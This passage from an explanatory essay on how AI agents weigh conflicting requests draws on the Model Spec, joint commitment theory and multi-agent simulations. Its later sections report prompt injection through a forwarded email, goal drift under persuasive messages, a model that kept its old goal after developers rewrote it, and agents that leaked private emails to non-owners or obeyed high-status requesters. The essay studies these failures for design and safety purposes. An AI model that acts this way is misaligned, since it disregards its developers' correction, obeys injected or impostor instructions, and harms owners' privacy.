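| Agent2Agent | May reject either task, or ask for more information first |
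| Model Spec, with the orchestrator's message as a user message and the bed agent's as tool output | Keeps the orchestrator's booking |
| Model Spec, with both as user messages | Gives the lift to the bed agent, because its message came later |
| Model Spec, with both as tool output | Follows neither, unless its developer or user has given one of them authority |

The Model Spec gives three answers because the 2025 version has no separate type of message for another agent. Its types are system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool. Whoever builds the hospital's software decides which type to use for each agent's messages, and may set their order of priority without noticing. A sensible model might realise that the bed agent isn't entitled to overrule the orchestrator, but it couldn't learn this from the rule about later messages.

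The builder can fix this with a developer-level instruction that the orchestrator's bookings take priority. The lift agent would then reliably keep the booking for X, though nobody would have weighed the sample's trip against the patient's. The lift agent should therefore tell the orchestrator about the clash. Programs can exchange such messages in seconds, and the orchestrator may have information about whether either trip can wait.

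### Knowing who is asking

The mixed rule gives people a reason to impersonate someone in authority. Impersonation can't happen in the 2005 system, because every agent knows about every action, including who made each request. But a courier in a corridor may have only a voice or a badge to identify whoever is asking.

The format of their conversations gives OpenAI's models some protection against impersonation. The application labels each message as coming from a developer, a user or a tool, and the model can't change the label. A user who types "I am the developer" is still labeled as a user. But the label shows only how the text reached the model, not who wrote it. OpenAI says the user label is also a catch-all for data the model needs. If an application pastes a stranger's email into a user message without marking it as a quotation, the stranger's instructions arrive with the user's authority.

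The kind of authentication that Agent2Agent's documentation recommends has a similar limit. It can show that a message came from the hospital's bed agent, but not that anyone at the hospital wanted the agent to send it.

Mistakes about identity matter more when an agent adopts requested goals almost automatically. A courier that weighs each request may notice something odd about an impostor's request, even if it believes the request came from the dispatcher. A courier that obeys the dispatcher without question won't check. Even an agent that adopts goals almost automatically should therefore be able to object to an instruction that makes no sense, whoever seems to have sent it.

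Checking every instruction strictly would block many genuine ones. Suppose the dispatcher sends 200 genuine instructions a day, and one forged instruction arrives each week. Over 20 weeks, a check that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine instructions and misses 5% of forgeries would stop about 19 of the 20 forgeries, but it would also block about 280 genuine instructions. That trade-off may be worthwhile for orders to hand a blood sample to a stranger, but not for orders to hold a door. A hospital could reserve its strictest check for instructions that would do serious damage if forged.

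### Requesters of equal rank

Ranking requesters doesn't settle a conflict between two of the same rank. Under OpenAI's rule, the later instruction prevails. This works well when one person changes their mind, for example by asking for a report in French and then in English. But if Fred and Sally are both users of Willie, the household robot, Willie will go back and forth between their requests, as it did when it always obeyed the latest one.

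The household could make Fred the owner and Sally a guest. Willie would then stop going back and forth, but it would fetch Fred's beer while Sally might be drowning. OpenAI's highest rules wouldn't clearly prevent this, because they are mostly prohibitions. A rule against causing harm doesn't obviously require Willie to rescue someone it hasn't put in danger.

Shapiro and colleagues' other suggestion, to give more weight to certain types of request, works better here. A designer could combine it with the ranking of requesters and use the result to choose a level in Khan and Lespérance's prioritised list, where 0 is the most important:

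| | Emergency | Timed task | Favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| From someone in authority | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| From anyone else | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Lower-numbered levels take priority. Willie goes to Sally because her rescue is at level 1 and Fred's beer is at level 3. X's delivery for the dispatcher is at level 2, so X stops for Y's bleeding patient, which is at level 1, but not for an armchair, which is at level 5.

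This arrangement gives requesters a reason to exaggerate, because anyone can move up to level 1 by claiming an emergency. The agent therefore has to check the facts as well as the requester's identity. The facts may be easier to check, since X can look at the trolley but can't tell by looking whether Y is a nurse.

Two requests can still be of the same type and come from people of the same rank. If two visitors report emergencies at opposite ends of the corridor, X can't use rank or request type to decide where to go. It would have to compare the emergencies or ask the dispatcher, who has authority over X and may know of another courier nearby. Doing nothing, the default OpenAI recommends when root rules conflict, would be the worst choice because X would help nobody.

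### Authority passed down a chain

An instruction often reaches an agent through other agents, and any of them can misreport it. The bed agent might tell the lift agent, "The orchestrator wants us to have the lift." If the message arrives as tool output, it has no authority under the Model Spec, even if the claim is true. The lift agent should ask the orchestrator.

The case is harder when the orchestrator itself makes the mistake. Suppose a nurse asks it to arrange a delivery, and while doing so it reads an email that contains the sentence "Cancel all lift bookings." It should ignore this sentence because the email is only tool output, but it treats the sentence as part of the job and tells the lift agent to cancel everything. The hospital's software passes this instruction on as a user message.

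The instruction has a user's authority when it reaches the lift agent, although it had none when the orchestrator read it. The lift agent can therefore follow the order of priority perfectly and still do what a stranger wanted.

Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk and adds a note that a model shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating. The note covers an orchestrator that delegates a task it isn't allowed to do itself, but it doesn't help if the orchestrator has been deceived into believing the task is legitimate.

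Setting limits for the lift agent directly would help. A developer-level instruction could forbid it from cancelling more than one booking without a person's approval, and no user message from the orchestrator could override that instruction. OpenAI's release notes describe a similar principle from September 2025, under which an agent acts only within an agreed scope that covers its permitted actions, subgoals and costs.

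Passing down the purpose of a request would also help. Smith and colleagues' definition allows this, because when one agent asks another to do part of a larger plan, the reason p can be the goal of the whole plan. If the lift agent knew it was helping with the nurse's delivery, it could see that cancelling every booking would defeat the purpose, and query the order. FIPA explicitly excluded requests nested inside other requests from its protocol.

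### Testing whether models follow the order

A clear order of priority is useful only if models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec.

OpenAI has published 596 test prompts that cover 225 points in the Spec, an average of fewer than three prompts per point. One of these points is that a model must follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher authority. If a model broke a particular rule 10% of the time, three independent prompts would reveal it only about 27% of the time. The prompts can give a broad picture of how well a model follows the Spec, but they are much weaker evidence about any single rule. OpenAI hopes to add more prompts and make them harder, more varied and more realistic.

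The prompts are short conversations, so they suit testing one decision better than following an instruction through several agents. A test of the mixed rule would also need to present the same request from different requesters. A lift agent that refused everything from the bed agent would seem to obey the orchestrator perfectly, but it might still refuse after the orchestrator told it to do whatever the bed agent asked.

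## Whether reassessment makes cooperation less reliable

An agent that can change its goals when asked can also change its mind after agreeing to a request. Suppose X promises to hold the door for Y's trolley, and two minutes later the dispatcher calls about an urgent sample. If X drives off, Y may be worse off than if X had refused at the start, when Y still had time to find a chair to prop the door open. Other people rely on an agent's settled plans, so a change of plan can let someone down. The harm depends on what X tells Y before leaving and whether anyone else can take over.

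### Four measures of reliability

An agent can be reliable in one sense and unreliable in another. Four quantities matter here:

- requests fulfilled, the share of all requests that get the requester what it asked for
- commitments kept, the share of accepted requests that the hearer carries out
- group payoff, what the agents achieve together minus the costs of helping and of failure
- losses to exploiters, what helpers give up for agents that take help and don't return it

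Suppose two couriers each get 100 requests. One accepts 60 and carries out 57 of them, and the other accepts all 100 and carries out 70. The second fulfils more requests but breaks 30 promises, while the first breaks three. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, the first courier is the better choice whenever the harm from a broken promise is more than about half the good from a fulfilled request.

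### Dropping a goal without stranding a partner

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, A and B, who set off in convoy, with A leading because B doesn't know the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. The example shows that such intentions aren't enough for acting together. If A realises that A doesn't know where B lives either, A's intention lapses and A can speed off without telling B. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B has recognised the road, and drive on.

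Their remedy is a joint commitment, a shared goal that no partner may drop without making sure the others know. It relies on a weaker kind of goal:

$$(\text{WG } x\; y\; p) = [\neg(\text{BEL } x\; p) \wedge (\text{GOAL } x\; \Diamond p)]$$
$$\vee\; [(\text{BEL } x\; p) \wedge (\text{GOAL } x\; \Diamond(\text{MB } x\; y\; p))]$$
$$\vee\; [(\text{BEL } x\; \Box\neg p) \wedge (\text{GOAL } x\; \Diamond(\text{MB } x\; y\; \Box\neg p))]$$

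In the first case, x is still pursuing p. In the other two, x believes p is already true, or that it never will be, and wants both partners to know. MB stands for mutual belief, which means each partner believes something, believes the other believes it, and so on.

Two agents have a joint commitment to p, for the reason q, if they meet this condition:

$$(\text{JPG } x\; y\; p\; q) = (\text{MB } x\; y\; \neg p) \wedge (\text{MG } x\; y\; p)$$
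$$\wedge\; (\text{UNTIL } [(\text{MB } x\; y\; p) \vee (\text{MB } x\; y\; \Box\neg p) \vee (\text{MB } x\; y\; \neg q)]\; (\text{WMG } x\; y\; p))$$

MG means the agents mutually believe that each wants p. WMG means they mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal. So each can rely on the other either to pursue p or to try to report on it. This lasts until they agree that p is true, that p is impossible, or that the reason for p no longer holds.

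Levesque and colleagues prove that a partner who privately finds the goal achieved or impossible acquires a persistent goal of making this mutually believed. In the convoy, this duty to inform means that B has to signal before turning off when B recognises the road. The convoy would break up if either driver gave up at the first doubt, and the duty makes it reasonable to carry on despite doubts. A can keep leading without knowing whether B still needs help, because B will tell A when the job is done.

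Smith and Cohen prove in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts* (1996) that a request followed by a confirmation creates a joint commitment between requester and hearer, and that a refusal releases the requester.

Reassessment makes an agent less reliable only when it leads the agent to drop a goal that another agent is relying on. A courier that thinks hard about Y's request and then declines hasn't broken any promise to Y. It would let someone down if it promised to help Y and then didn't, or if it abandoned its delivery for the dispatcher to help Y.

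### When the courier reconsiders

Suppose X confirms at 9:40 that it will hold the door until 9:45, and the dispatcher calls at 9:42. Under the 1990 definition, X has no ground for leaving, because the goal hasn't been achieved, X can still hold the door, and Y still has its reason for wanting it held. A change in X's preferences doesn't count as a ground. A joint commitment therefore doesn't by itself allow a partner to reassess.

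The missing permission can come from the reason, q. Levesque and colleagues mention that partners can use q as an escape clause, for example to give the commitment an expiry date. X and Y could agree that X will hold the door unless the dispatcher urgently needs X. When the dispatcher calls with an urgent need, q no longer holds, and X may stop holding the door.

Under the 1990 definition, X must keep the goal of holding the door until both partners believe that the condition has failed, yet X has no duty to tell Y. Smith and Cohen add a fourth case to the weak goal, in which an agent believes that the condition q is false and wants both partners to know. X can then drop the door goal as soon as the dispatcher calls, but it acquires a persistent goal of telling Y, so it has to try again if Y doesn't hear the first time.

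If Y is still fetching the trolley, a warning is probably enough, because Y can look for a chair on the way back instead of finding the door shut. If the trolley is already halfway through the doorway, a warning is little use. The definitions specify what Y must know, but not how long X must stay after telling Y. A hospital could add a notice period, requiring X to stay until the doorway is clear or 30 seconds have passed.

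Notice also depends on working communication. Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always reach the right mutual belief, but a courier with a broken loudspeaker could not. They add that there is no joint commitment if one partner suspects the other of not sharing the goal. A courier that often left without an agreed reason would give people grounds for that suspicion. An explicit escape clause helps because Y knows in advance why X might leave.

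### Breaking a commitment for a better offer

Joint commitment theory specifies how to leave a commitment, but not how often leaving is worthwhile. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues studied this in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (2002), using a simulation called SPIRE. In the main setting, 60 agents work as a team for 52 simulated weeks. Each week has 2,000 tasks, 50 in each of 40 time slots. The agents also receive 600 outside offers a week, each of which conflicts with a task the recipient has already taken on.

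Tasks pay between 5 and 100, and offers pay between 100 and 195. An agent that accepts an offer defaults on its task. If another agent is free, it does the task and earns the pay; otherwise the task goes undone. The team shares the cost of the default equally, and the cost is higher if nobody takes over. Grosz and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each setting, leaving out the first ten weeks of each run.

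They compared two ways to discourage defaults. Under the ranking policy, agents with better records get first pick of some of the tasks. Each agent's score changes from week to week as follows:

$$s_{w+1} = 0.5\,s_w - d - 5D$$

Here d counts that week's defaults in which someone took over, and D counts those in which nobody did. A single default with no replacement lowers the score by 5, and the score is still 0.625 lower three weeks later. Under the discount policy, a central program assigns tasks at random, but an agent with a bad record gets less pay for some of them.

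An agent compares what it would earn by defaulting on a commitment with what it would earn by keeping it, including the effect on its future pay. It can also weigh "brownie points", a private measure of how good a team member it has been. An agent that weighed only brownie points would never default.

Agents that defaulted some of the time earned the highest average incomes. Under the ranking policy, agents did best when brownie points had a tenth of the weight in their decisions. With less weight on brownie points, they defaulted so often that the shared costs outweighed their gains, and with more, they turned down too many good offers. Under the discount policy, the highest-earning agents gave brownie points no weight, but they cared much more about future pay and defaulted less.

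Much depended on whether anyone could take over. The table shows how often nobody was free to replace an agent that received an offer:

| Outside offers, as a share of tasks | Ranking policy | Discount policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.91% | 0.94% |
| 30% | 5.15% | 1.98% |
| 50% | 25.45% | 3.79% |
| 75% | 47.81% | 5.56% |

Under the ranking policy, average income rose until offers reached 30% of tasks, then fell because defaults used up the available replacements. Under the discount policy, agents could estimate the penalty more accurately and cut back on defaults more sharply, so average income kept rising slightly. The team's income from its own tasks fell under both policies as offers became more common.

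Whether the defaults were good for the group depends on who benefits from the offers. Grosz and colleagues didn't count income from offers as group income. If the offered work goes to an outside client, they were right to exclude it, and the team loses by defaulting more. The hospital benefits from both the sample and the trolley, so average income from tasks and offers together is closer to its payoff.

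The simulation also makes defaulting unusually attractive, because every offer pays at least as much as any task, whereas most requests in a corridor are worth less than an urgent sample. The results therefore support leaving a task for something clearly better when someone else can take over, but not changing plans freely. SPIRE also looks for a replacement immediately, as if the defaulting agent always gave notice, so no one waits for an agent that isn't coming.

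Heavier penalties would make agents keep more commitments but could also make them reluctant to accept any. Grosz and colleagues describe an experiment by Teague and Sonenberg in which agents could take on a joint task and later abandon it for a more valuable one. A fee for abandoning tasks generally led to lower group payoffs than brownie points did, because agents that expected a better offer avoided committing.

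### What helping costs the helper

How much an agent loses by helping also affects which requests it should accept. In Mohamed and Huhns's simulation of the mattress example, cars travel along a road 32 units long, and some of them drop mattresses. Steering round a mattress takes a driver 5 time steps, and removing it takes 10. Removing one therefore takes the driver 5 extra steps but saves 5 for each later driver who would have met it, so the group breaks even with one such driver and saves time with two or more.

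In the simulation, average journeys were shorter on roads full of benevolent drivers at every level of traffic, although the difference was small on very crowded roads. The advantage disappeared when the chance of a new mattress appearing at each step rose above about 40%, because another mattress would soon replace the one a driver had removed, and drivers ran out of spare time. In mixed traffic, journeys became much faster once more than 20% of drivers were benevolent, but improved little more above 50%.

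These drivers remove mattresses without being asked and stop when continuing would make them late, so in the terms used here they are closer to helpful agents than to benevolent ones. The results show that a group can gain a lot from members who help only when they have time, even if not every member does so. The results don't show what would happen if drivers gave up their own deadlines.

Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, simulated something closer to benevolence in the sense used here. Their agents work on their own tasks, some of which are much more likely to succeed with another agent's help. An agent that agrees to help permanently abandons its current task. An agent's willingness is the probability that it will agree to help, so an agent with a willingness of 1 always agrees.

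When only a tenth of tasks needed help, agents that never helped completed about 30% of those tasks, the success rate the simulation gives an agent working alone. Willing agents completed more, without dropping noticeably more tasks. But when every task needed help, agents again completed only about 30%, and dropped more tasks than in any other condition. Each favour interrupted a task that might have been a favour to someone else. Populations of 10 and 30 agents gave similar results.

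Frasheri and colleagues also let agents adjust their willingness. An agent became less willing if it was dropping more than 70% of its tasks and more willing if it was dropping less than 30%. This is a crude kind of reassessment, since the agent considers its own record and not what the current request is for. Still, when few tasks needed help, groups of these agents completed more tasks than groups with a fixed willingness.

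### Working out whether help is worthwhile

A more careful agent estimates how much good its help would do. *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who are cooking for a dinner party. Alice learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. She thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob is making mushroom puffs, but her own dish may burn if she goes to find him. If serving the puffs would make the dinner 10 points worse, and Bob could easily make something else, then telling him saves an expected 7 points. Alice should go if the expected loss from leaving the stove is smaller than that.

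They tested this rule in Colored Trails, a board game for research on decision-making. A player hands in a coloured chip to move onto a square of the same colour, and some squares can turn into traps. Only one player can see the traps, and neither can see the other's chips. The player who sees the traps can give away chips or warn about traps, and the other player can ask where the traps are. Finishing the main task earns 100 points, and reaching a smaller goal earns 10. Each player's score depends partly on the other's.

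Kamar and colleagues ran 500 games in each condition. Players who gave away a chip only when they expected it to raise the joint score did better than players who gave chips away at random. They also did better than players who never gave any away, but this second advantage shrank when they knew little about their partner's chips, and it wasn't always statistically significant. So a helper that can't tell what its partner needs may do little better by deciding case by case than by never helping.

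They compared four rules for warnings: warn when it seems worthwhile, ask when it seems worthwhile, always warn, and never communicate. At every communication cost and level of uncertainty, at least one of the two selective rules did at least as well as the rigid ones. Selective warning worked best when the player who could see the traps had a good idea of the partner's chips. Asking worked well when traps changed often, because the partner then expected changes and knew to ask. Asking may also cost more, since it takes a question and an answer.

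Kamar and colleagues point out that theories of joint commitment leave out the time and other resources that communication takes. This is a fair objection to a duty to inform that has no exceptions. A robot that has to drive back across a building to report that it has finished might do better to leave a message. But the objection hardly applies to a courier standing next to Y, because the courier can say "I have to go" in a second or two.

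The experiment is weaker evidence about the three rules than it may seem. Both players want a high joint score, so neither has to give up a private goal for the other. Random giving is also a poor stand-in for benevolence, because a benevolent agent responds to what its partner asks for. The comparison is better evidence that agents should estimate the value of help than that they should be able to refuse a request.

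### Helpers among exploiters

An agent that always helps is easy to exploit. In a second set of simulations, Frasheri and colleagues mixed two kinds of agents. Helpers began with a willingness of 1 to give help and 0 to ask for it, and exploiters began with the reverse. About one task in five needed help, and both values could change during the simulation.

They then added a rule under which an agent considers how helpful the requester and the whole population have been towards it. If both have been unhelpful, the agent's chance of helping falls to about one in ten. A requester that has been helpful gets more help even in an unhelpful population. If the population is helpful and only the requester isn't, the agent gives the requester a few chances before cutting it off. Frasheri and colleagues ran three cases, with 10 and with 30 agents:

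| Population | What happened with the added rule |
|---|---|
| One helper, the rest exploiters | The helper did more work on its own tasks than on other agents' tasks, the reverse of what happened without the rule |
| One exploiter, the rest helpers | With 10 agents, the exploiter completed fewer tasks that needed help. With 30, it prospered for longer |
| Half of each | Helpers completed more tasks on average than exploiters, but fewer than they did when nearly everyone was a helper |

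The larger population protected the exploiter because each agent learned only from its own experience. Suppose each helper stops helping an exploiter after three refusals. With nine helpers, the exploiter can refuse 27 requests before they all stop, and with 29 helpers it can refuse 87. If the helpers shared their records, three refusals would be enough to stop them all in either case, although an agent could then damage a rival with false reports.

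In a version of the second case with 10 agents, the lone exploiter became more helpful and completed more tasks than the exploiter that didn't change. This suggests a reassessing population can leave an exploiter worse off than if it helped, as well as limit exploitation. The evidence is thin, since Frasheri and colleagues averaged only three runs per setting. In the case of the lone helper, they also ran the simulation for three hours with the rule and one hour without it, so that agents had time to learn. The rule does little for a helper that hasn't yet met many exploiters.

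Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, started from the same problem, that designers of open systems can't assume other people's agents will cooperate. Mohamed and Huhns report that his agents helped those that had helped them before or could help them later, and that this served an individual agent better in the long run than pure selfishness. Like the winner of Axelrod's tournaments, a reciprocating agent has to risk doing the first favour, which benefits it only if the agents meet again.

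Helpers may not always need such protection. *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance* (Cesta and Miceli, 1996) simulated solitary, parasitic, selfish and "social" agents. The social agents, which both gave and sought help, could tolerate exploiters without serious harm to the system. *Help Under Risky Conditions* (Cesta and Miceli, 1996) then varied the amount of resources, the point at which agents started helping, and the proportion of exploiters. The social strategy still worked, with a few exceptions. Later experiments in *Coexisting agents* (Cesta and Miceli, 2001) showed that the danger from each kind of exploiter depended on the environment.

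These results seem to conflict with what happened to the lone helper because the two sets of helpers behaved differently. Cesta and Miceli's social agents both gave and asked for help, so they could recover from one another some of what they lost to exploiters. Frasheri and colleagues' helpers never asked at first, and a lone helper has no other helper to ask. A helper's losses therefore depend on both how many exploiters it meets and whether it has other helpers to turn to.

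Agents can also exploit a team by breaking more commitments than their partners. In SPIRE, Grosz and colleagues mixed responsible agents, which counted brownie points, with less responsible agents, which didn't. The less responsible agents earned slightly more because they kept all the pay from their outside offers while everyone shared the cost of their defaults. But a team of only less responsible agents earned less per member than a team of responsible ones. Both kinds earned more as the share of responsible agents grew.

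Grosz and colleagues wrongly expected responsible agents to do better than irresponsible ones when outside offers were less common. They still think designers have little reason to build irresponsible agents, because the gain is so small. That may be optimistic if a company sells thousands of agents, where small gains would add up. Making the defaulting agent pay the whole cost would remove the advantage, but they expect it would also effectively stop agents from defaulting and substantially lower their incomes.

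### Requests that bind and proposals that don't

Reliability matters to the requester too, since it has to plan around the possibility of a refusal. In *Demonstration 3*, McEleney (2006) compared two ways for one agent to ask another for information: a "request", which the hearer has agreed in advance always to comply with, and a "proposal", which it can decline. Using agents that assign probabilities to their beliefs, McEleney calculated the value of each for different combinations of beliefs and found that each was the best choice for a range of them.

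An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose holding the door gains 4 points if X is free and loses 6 if X is carrying something urgent. A binding request needs no discussion. A proposal lets X decline when it is busy, but discussing it subtracts 1 point either way.

| Y's estimate that X is free | Value of a binding request | Value of a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
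| 70% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The binding request is better when Y is more than about 83% sure that X is free. So compliance works best when the requester already knows most of what the hearer knows, as a dispatcher with a live map of its couriers might. Y, who has just met X in a corridor, would usually do better to propose.

The value of a binding request also depends on the hearer honouring the agreement behind it. In another part of the thesis, *Request and propose* (2006), McEleney notes that a hearer whose beliefs differ from the requester's may prefer another plan, and that breaking the agreement is then its rational choice. McEleney suggests that there may be a range of acts between requesting and proposing, and that requesters should allow for the chance that the hearer will back out. A promise to hold the door unless the dispatcher calls would be one such intermediate act. McEleney left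 experiments with self-interested agents for future work.

### Which conditions favour which rule

None of these simulations compared benevolent, helpful and reassessing agents on the same requests, so they can't provide a single ranking. They do suggest when each rule is likely to do well:

| Rule | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Few tasks need help, and requesters know when hearers are free | Requests keep interrupting other work, or exploiters outnumber helpers |
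| Helpful | Help is cheap and agents often have time to spare | Nearly everyone is busy, or a new request matters more than the old goal |
| Reassessing | Alternatives differ a lot in value, and someone else can take over | Nobody can take over, or the agent can't tell what its help is worth |

The entry about important requests is derived from the rule rather than from a simulation, because Mohamed and Huhns's simulated drivers never encountered an emergency that would justify being late.

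The best rule depends on how much an agent gives up by helping. When it gives up almost nothing, all three rules lead to much the same behaviour, because the request seldom conflicts with its goals. When it would give up a great deal, a helpful agent and a well-informed reassessing agent will both usually refuse. The rules differ most between these extremes, where only some requests are worth dropping a goal for. A reassessing agent has the most to gain there, but it also needs good estimates.

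Repeated meetings let agents withhold help from exploiters and give better tasks to partners with good records. A hospital's couriers meet the same nurses every day, so they could learn who asks for help unnecessarily. They have no record for a one-time visitor, but they could still judge the visitor's request on its merits, since a bleeding patient is a reason to help even if the visitor never returns the favor.

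All of these worlds are much simpler than a hospital. In SPIRE, any agent can do any task, every task takes one time slot, and an agent knows exactly what an offer will pay. Kamar and colleagues assume that agents are truthful. Frasheri and colleagues represent a task as a pause or a loop in a program, so help with one task is much like help with any other. No agent in the experiments by Grosz, Kamar or Frasheri and their colleagues exaggerates the urgency of its task, or argues with a hearer until the hearer gives in, as a language model might.

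The simulations also leave out much of the harm that changing one's mind can do. In SPIRE, an agent always defaults before its task begins, and a replacement can do the whole task just as well. Y can't replace X so easily once the trolley is in the doorway. A more realistic test would let agents abandon tasks partway through and penalize them for the work their partners had already done in reliance on the promise.

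## Whether an agent open to argument can be talked out of its task

A courier that stops when Y mentions a bleeding patient will also stop when Y only pretends to have one. An agent that reassesses its task can therefore make two errors. X can abandon an urgent sample for a bad reason, or it can drive past a real emergency. X could prevent the first error by ignoring everything people tell it, or the second by believing everything, but it is hard to reduce both at once.

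### Threats, rewards and appeals

Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, describe agents that try to change what other agents intend to do. Their opening example has two robots on Mars, each working for itself. One asks the other to dig for a mineral, and the other refuses. The first can then threaten to break the other's antenna, or offer to help move its equipment tomorrow. The agents can use six kinds of argument, all familiar from human negotiation:

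| Argument | What Y might tell X | What X considers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "If you don't hold the door, I'll lock the lift." | How bad that would be, and how often Y carries out threats |
| Future reward | "If you hold it, I'll load your samples tomorrow." | How much work that would save, and how often Y keeps promises |
| Past promise | "You said you'd help me today." | Whether X did promise |
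| Counterexample | "You stopped last week and still delivered on time." | Whether that happened |
| Prevailing practice | "The other couriers stop here and are never late." | Whether couriers with the same goal did stop |
| Self-interest | "If my trolley gets stuck, you'll be stuck behind it." | Whether helping would really benefit X |

Kraus and colleagues don't assume that agents are honest, so the hearer, X, evaluates a message before changing anything in response. X first checks whether the request conflicts with its current goals and whether the argument is convincing, which for the last four kinds of argument mostly means whether it is true. X agrees if there is no conflict and the argument is convincing, and refuses if there is a conflict and the argument is unconvincing. In all other cases, and for every threat or promised reward, X calculates an acceptance value and agrees if it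 exceeds a threshold the designer chose.

For a threat, with simpler symbols than the original, the acceptance value is:

$$\left[\frac{n_r + p(n_t - n_r) + 1}{n_a + 1} + 2\,\frac{h_r + p(h_t - h_r) + 1}{h_a + 1}\right] \times \frac{v_a + 1}{v_r - p(v_r - v_t) + 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in X's plan, $h$ is the number of those steps that need another agent's help, and $v$ is the value of the goals X would achieve. The subscript $a$ means that X accepts, $r$ that it refuses, and $t$ that it refuses and Y carries out the threat. The share of Y's past threats that it has carried out is $p$. Steps that need help count double because X would have to persuade another agent to do them.

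Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 9 to X and a late one 4. If Y locks the lift, X can't deliver until the afternoon, which is worth 1. Suppose also that X's plan has the same number of steps in every case, so the part in square brackets equals 3. The acceptance value is 1.5 if Y has carried out none of its threats, 2.5 if it has carried out half of them, and 7.5 if it has carried out all of them. With a threshold of 3, X gives in only in the last case.

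The formula makes X most obedient to people who always carry out their threats, so anyone who regularly wants its help has a reason to build a record of doing so. Neither of the other two rules has this weakness. A benevolent courier holds the door without a threat. A helpful one keeps its persistent goal of delivering, because a threat to lock the lift doesn't make the delivery impossible or pointless until Y locks it. A designer could also have a reassessing courier ignore threats but still listen to everything else. X would sometimes be worse off as a result, but people would have less reason to threaten it.

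Rewards are harder to dismiss, since both sides can gain from them. In a demonstration by Kraus and colleagues, two agents rearrange blocks, and each can move only some of them. They want the same arrangement except for one block. The first agent twice refuses to put that block where the second wants it, then agrees when the second promises to move a different block in the next round. The second agent gains 5 immediately, but keeping the promise means achieving a goal worth 16 instead of one worth 20. In the next round, it follows its own preference and refuses to move the block until the first agent reminds it of the promise. The promise therefore gave the first agent an argument to use later, but did not give the second a persistent goal.

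### Pressure on language models

A language model receives both its task and other people's arguments as text, and it has no acceptance formula that a designer could adjust. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether such arguments make a model stray from its task, which they call goal drift. The model manages a fictional investment fund. Its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and it can't do both. It then receives news stories and emails that contain arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch.

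The drift score compares what the model buys under pressure with what it buys when left alone. If it puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. All four models drifted, scoring from 0.51 to 0.93 when simply told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 when simply told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic prompt telling the model to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words).

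Models soon became much better at resisting goal drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with an emphatic prompt and later models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 rounds of trading, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift.

Menon and colleagues then gave each model a record of 30 rounds in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the assigned goal, and had the model take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Versions that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the goal. In a longer and more complicated handover, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten rounds.

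These models resisted open argument but then copied a predecessor's mistakes. In the hospital example, X might refuse everyone who asks it to stop, but begin stopping for everyone after taking over a shift from a courier that did. A defence that checks only for persuasive messages would miss this. But results varied a good deal between runs, and the effect was much weaker in a second setting, a simulated emergency department.

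### When resistance is the mistake

The model's task in the simulated emergency department, set by the system prompt, is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The administration sends messages urging it to treat the sickest first. Critical patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first, which counts as success on the drift score.

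That is a fair test of whether a model follows instructions. But a courier just as steady would drive past Y's bleeding patient and get an excellent score. Drift scores measure how far an agent moves from its assigned goal, not whether it had good reason to move. A low score is therefore evidence only that the agent doesn't give up its goal when it should keep it.

Menon and colleagues did use the trading game to test for the opposite error, keeping an old goal after the instructions change. After the models had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, even though the new goal was a direct instruction and no persuasion was needed. The version of Claude that reasons at length usually switched.

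The standard Claude model also made the first error. When the system prompt asked for profit and a user message straight afterwards asked for low emissions, it consistently followed the user. Yet the same model had kept an old goal after its designer replaced it. The most likely explanation is the record of past trades, which was long when the model kept the old goal and absent when it followed the user. If that is right, the model had no general tendency to keep or drop its goals, and a designer would have to test it in both situations.

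### Requests from strangers and colleagues

The messages in the trading game openly opposed the model's task, but a request can succeed more easily if it seems unrelated to the task. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who didn't own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious. One agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the person asking. Nobody had to argue an agent out of its task. The requests conflicted with the owner's privacy, which the agent would have had to consider unprompted.

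The requester's status also affects whether an agent complies, even when it shouldn't. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) paired agents of unequal status and had one ask the other for something it should refuse. Agents complied more often when the requester had the higher status. A hospital might well want X to take instructions from a senior doctor, but a harmful request is just as harmful when a senior doctor makes it.

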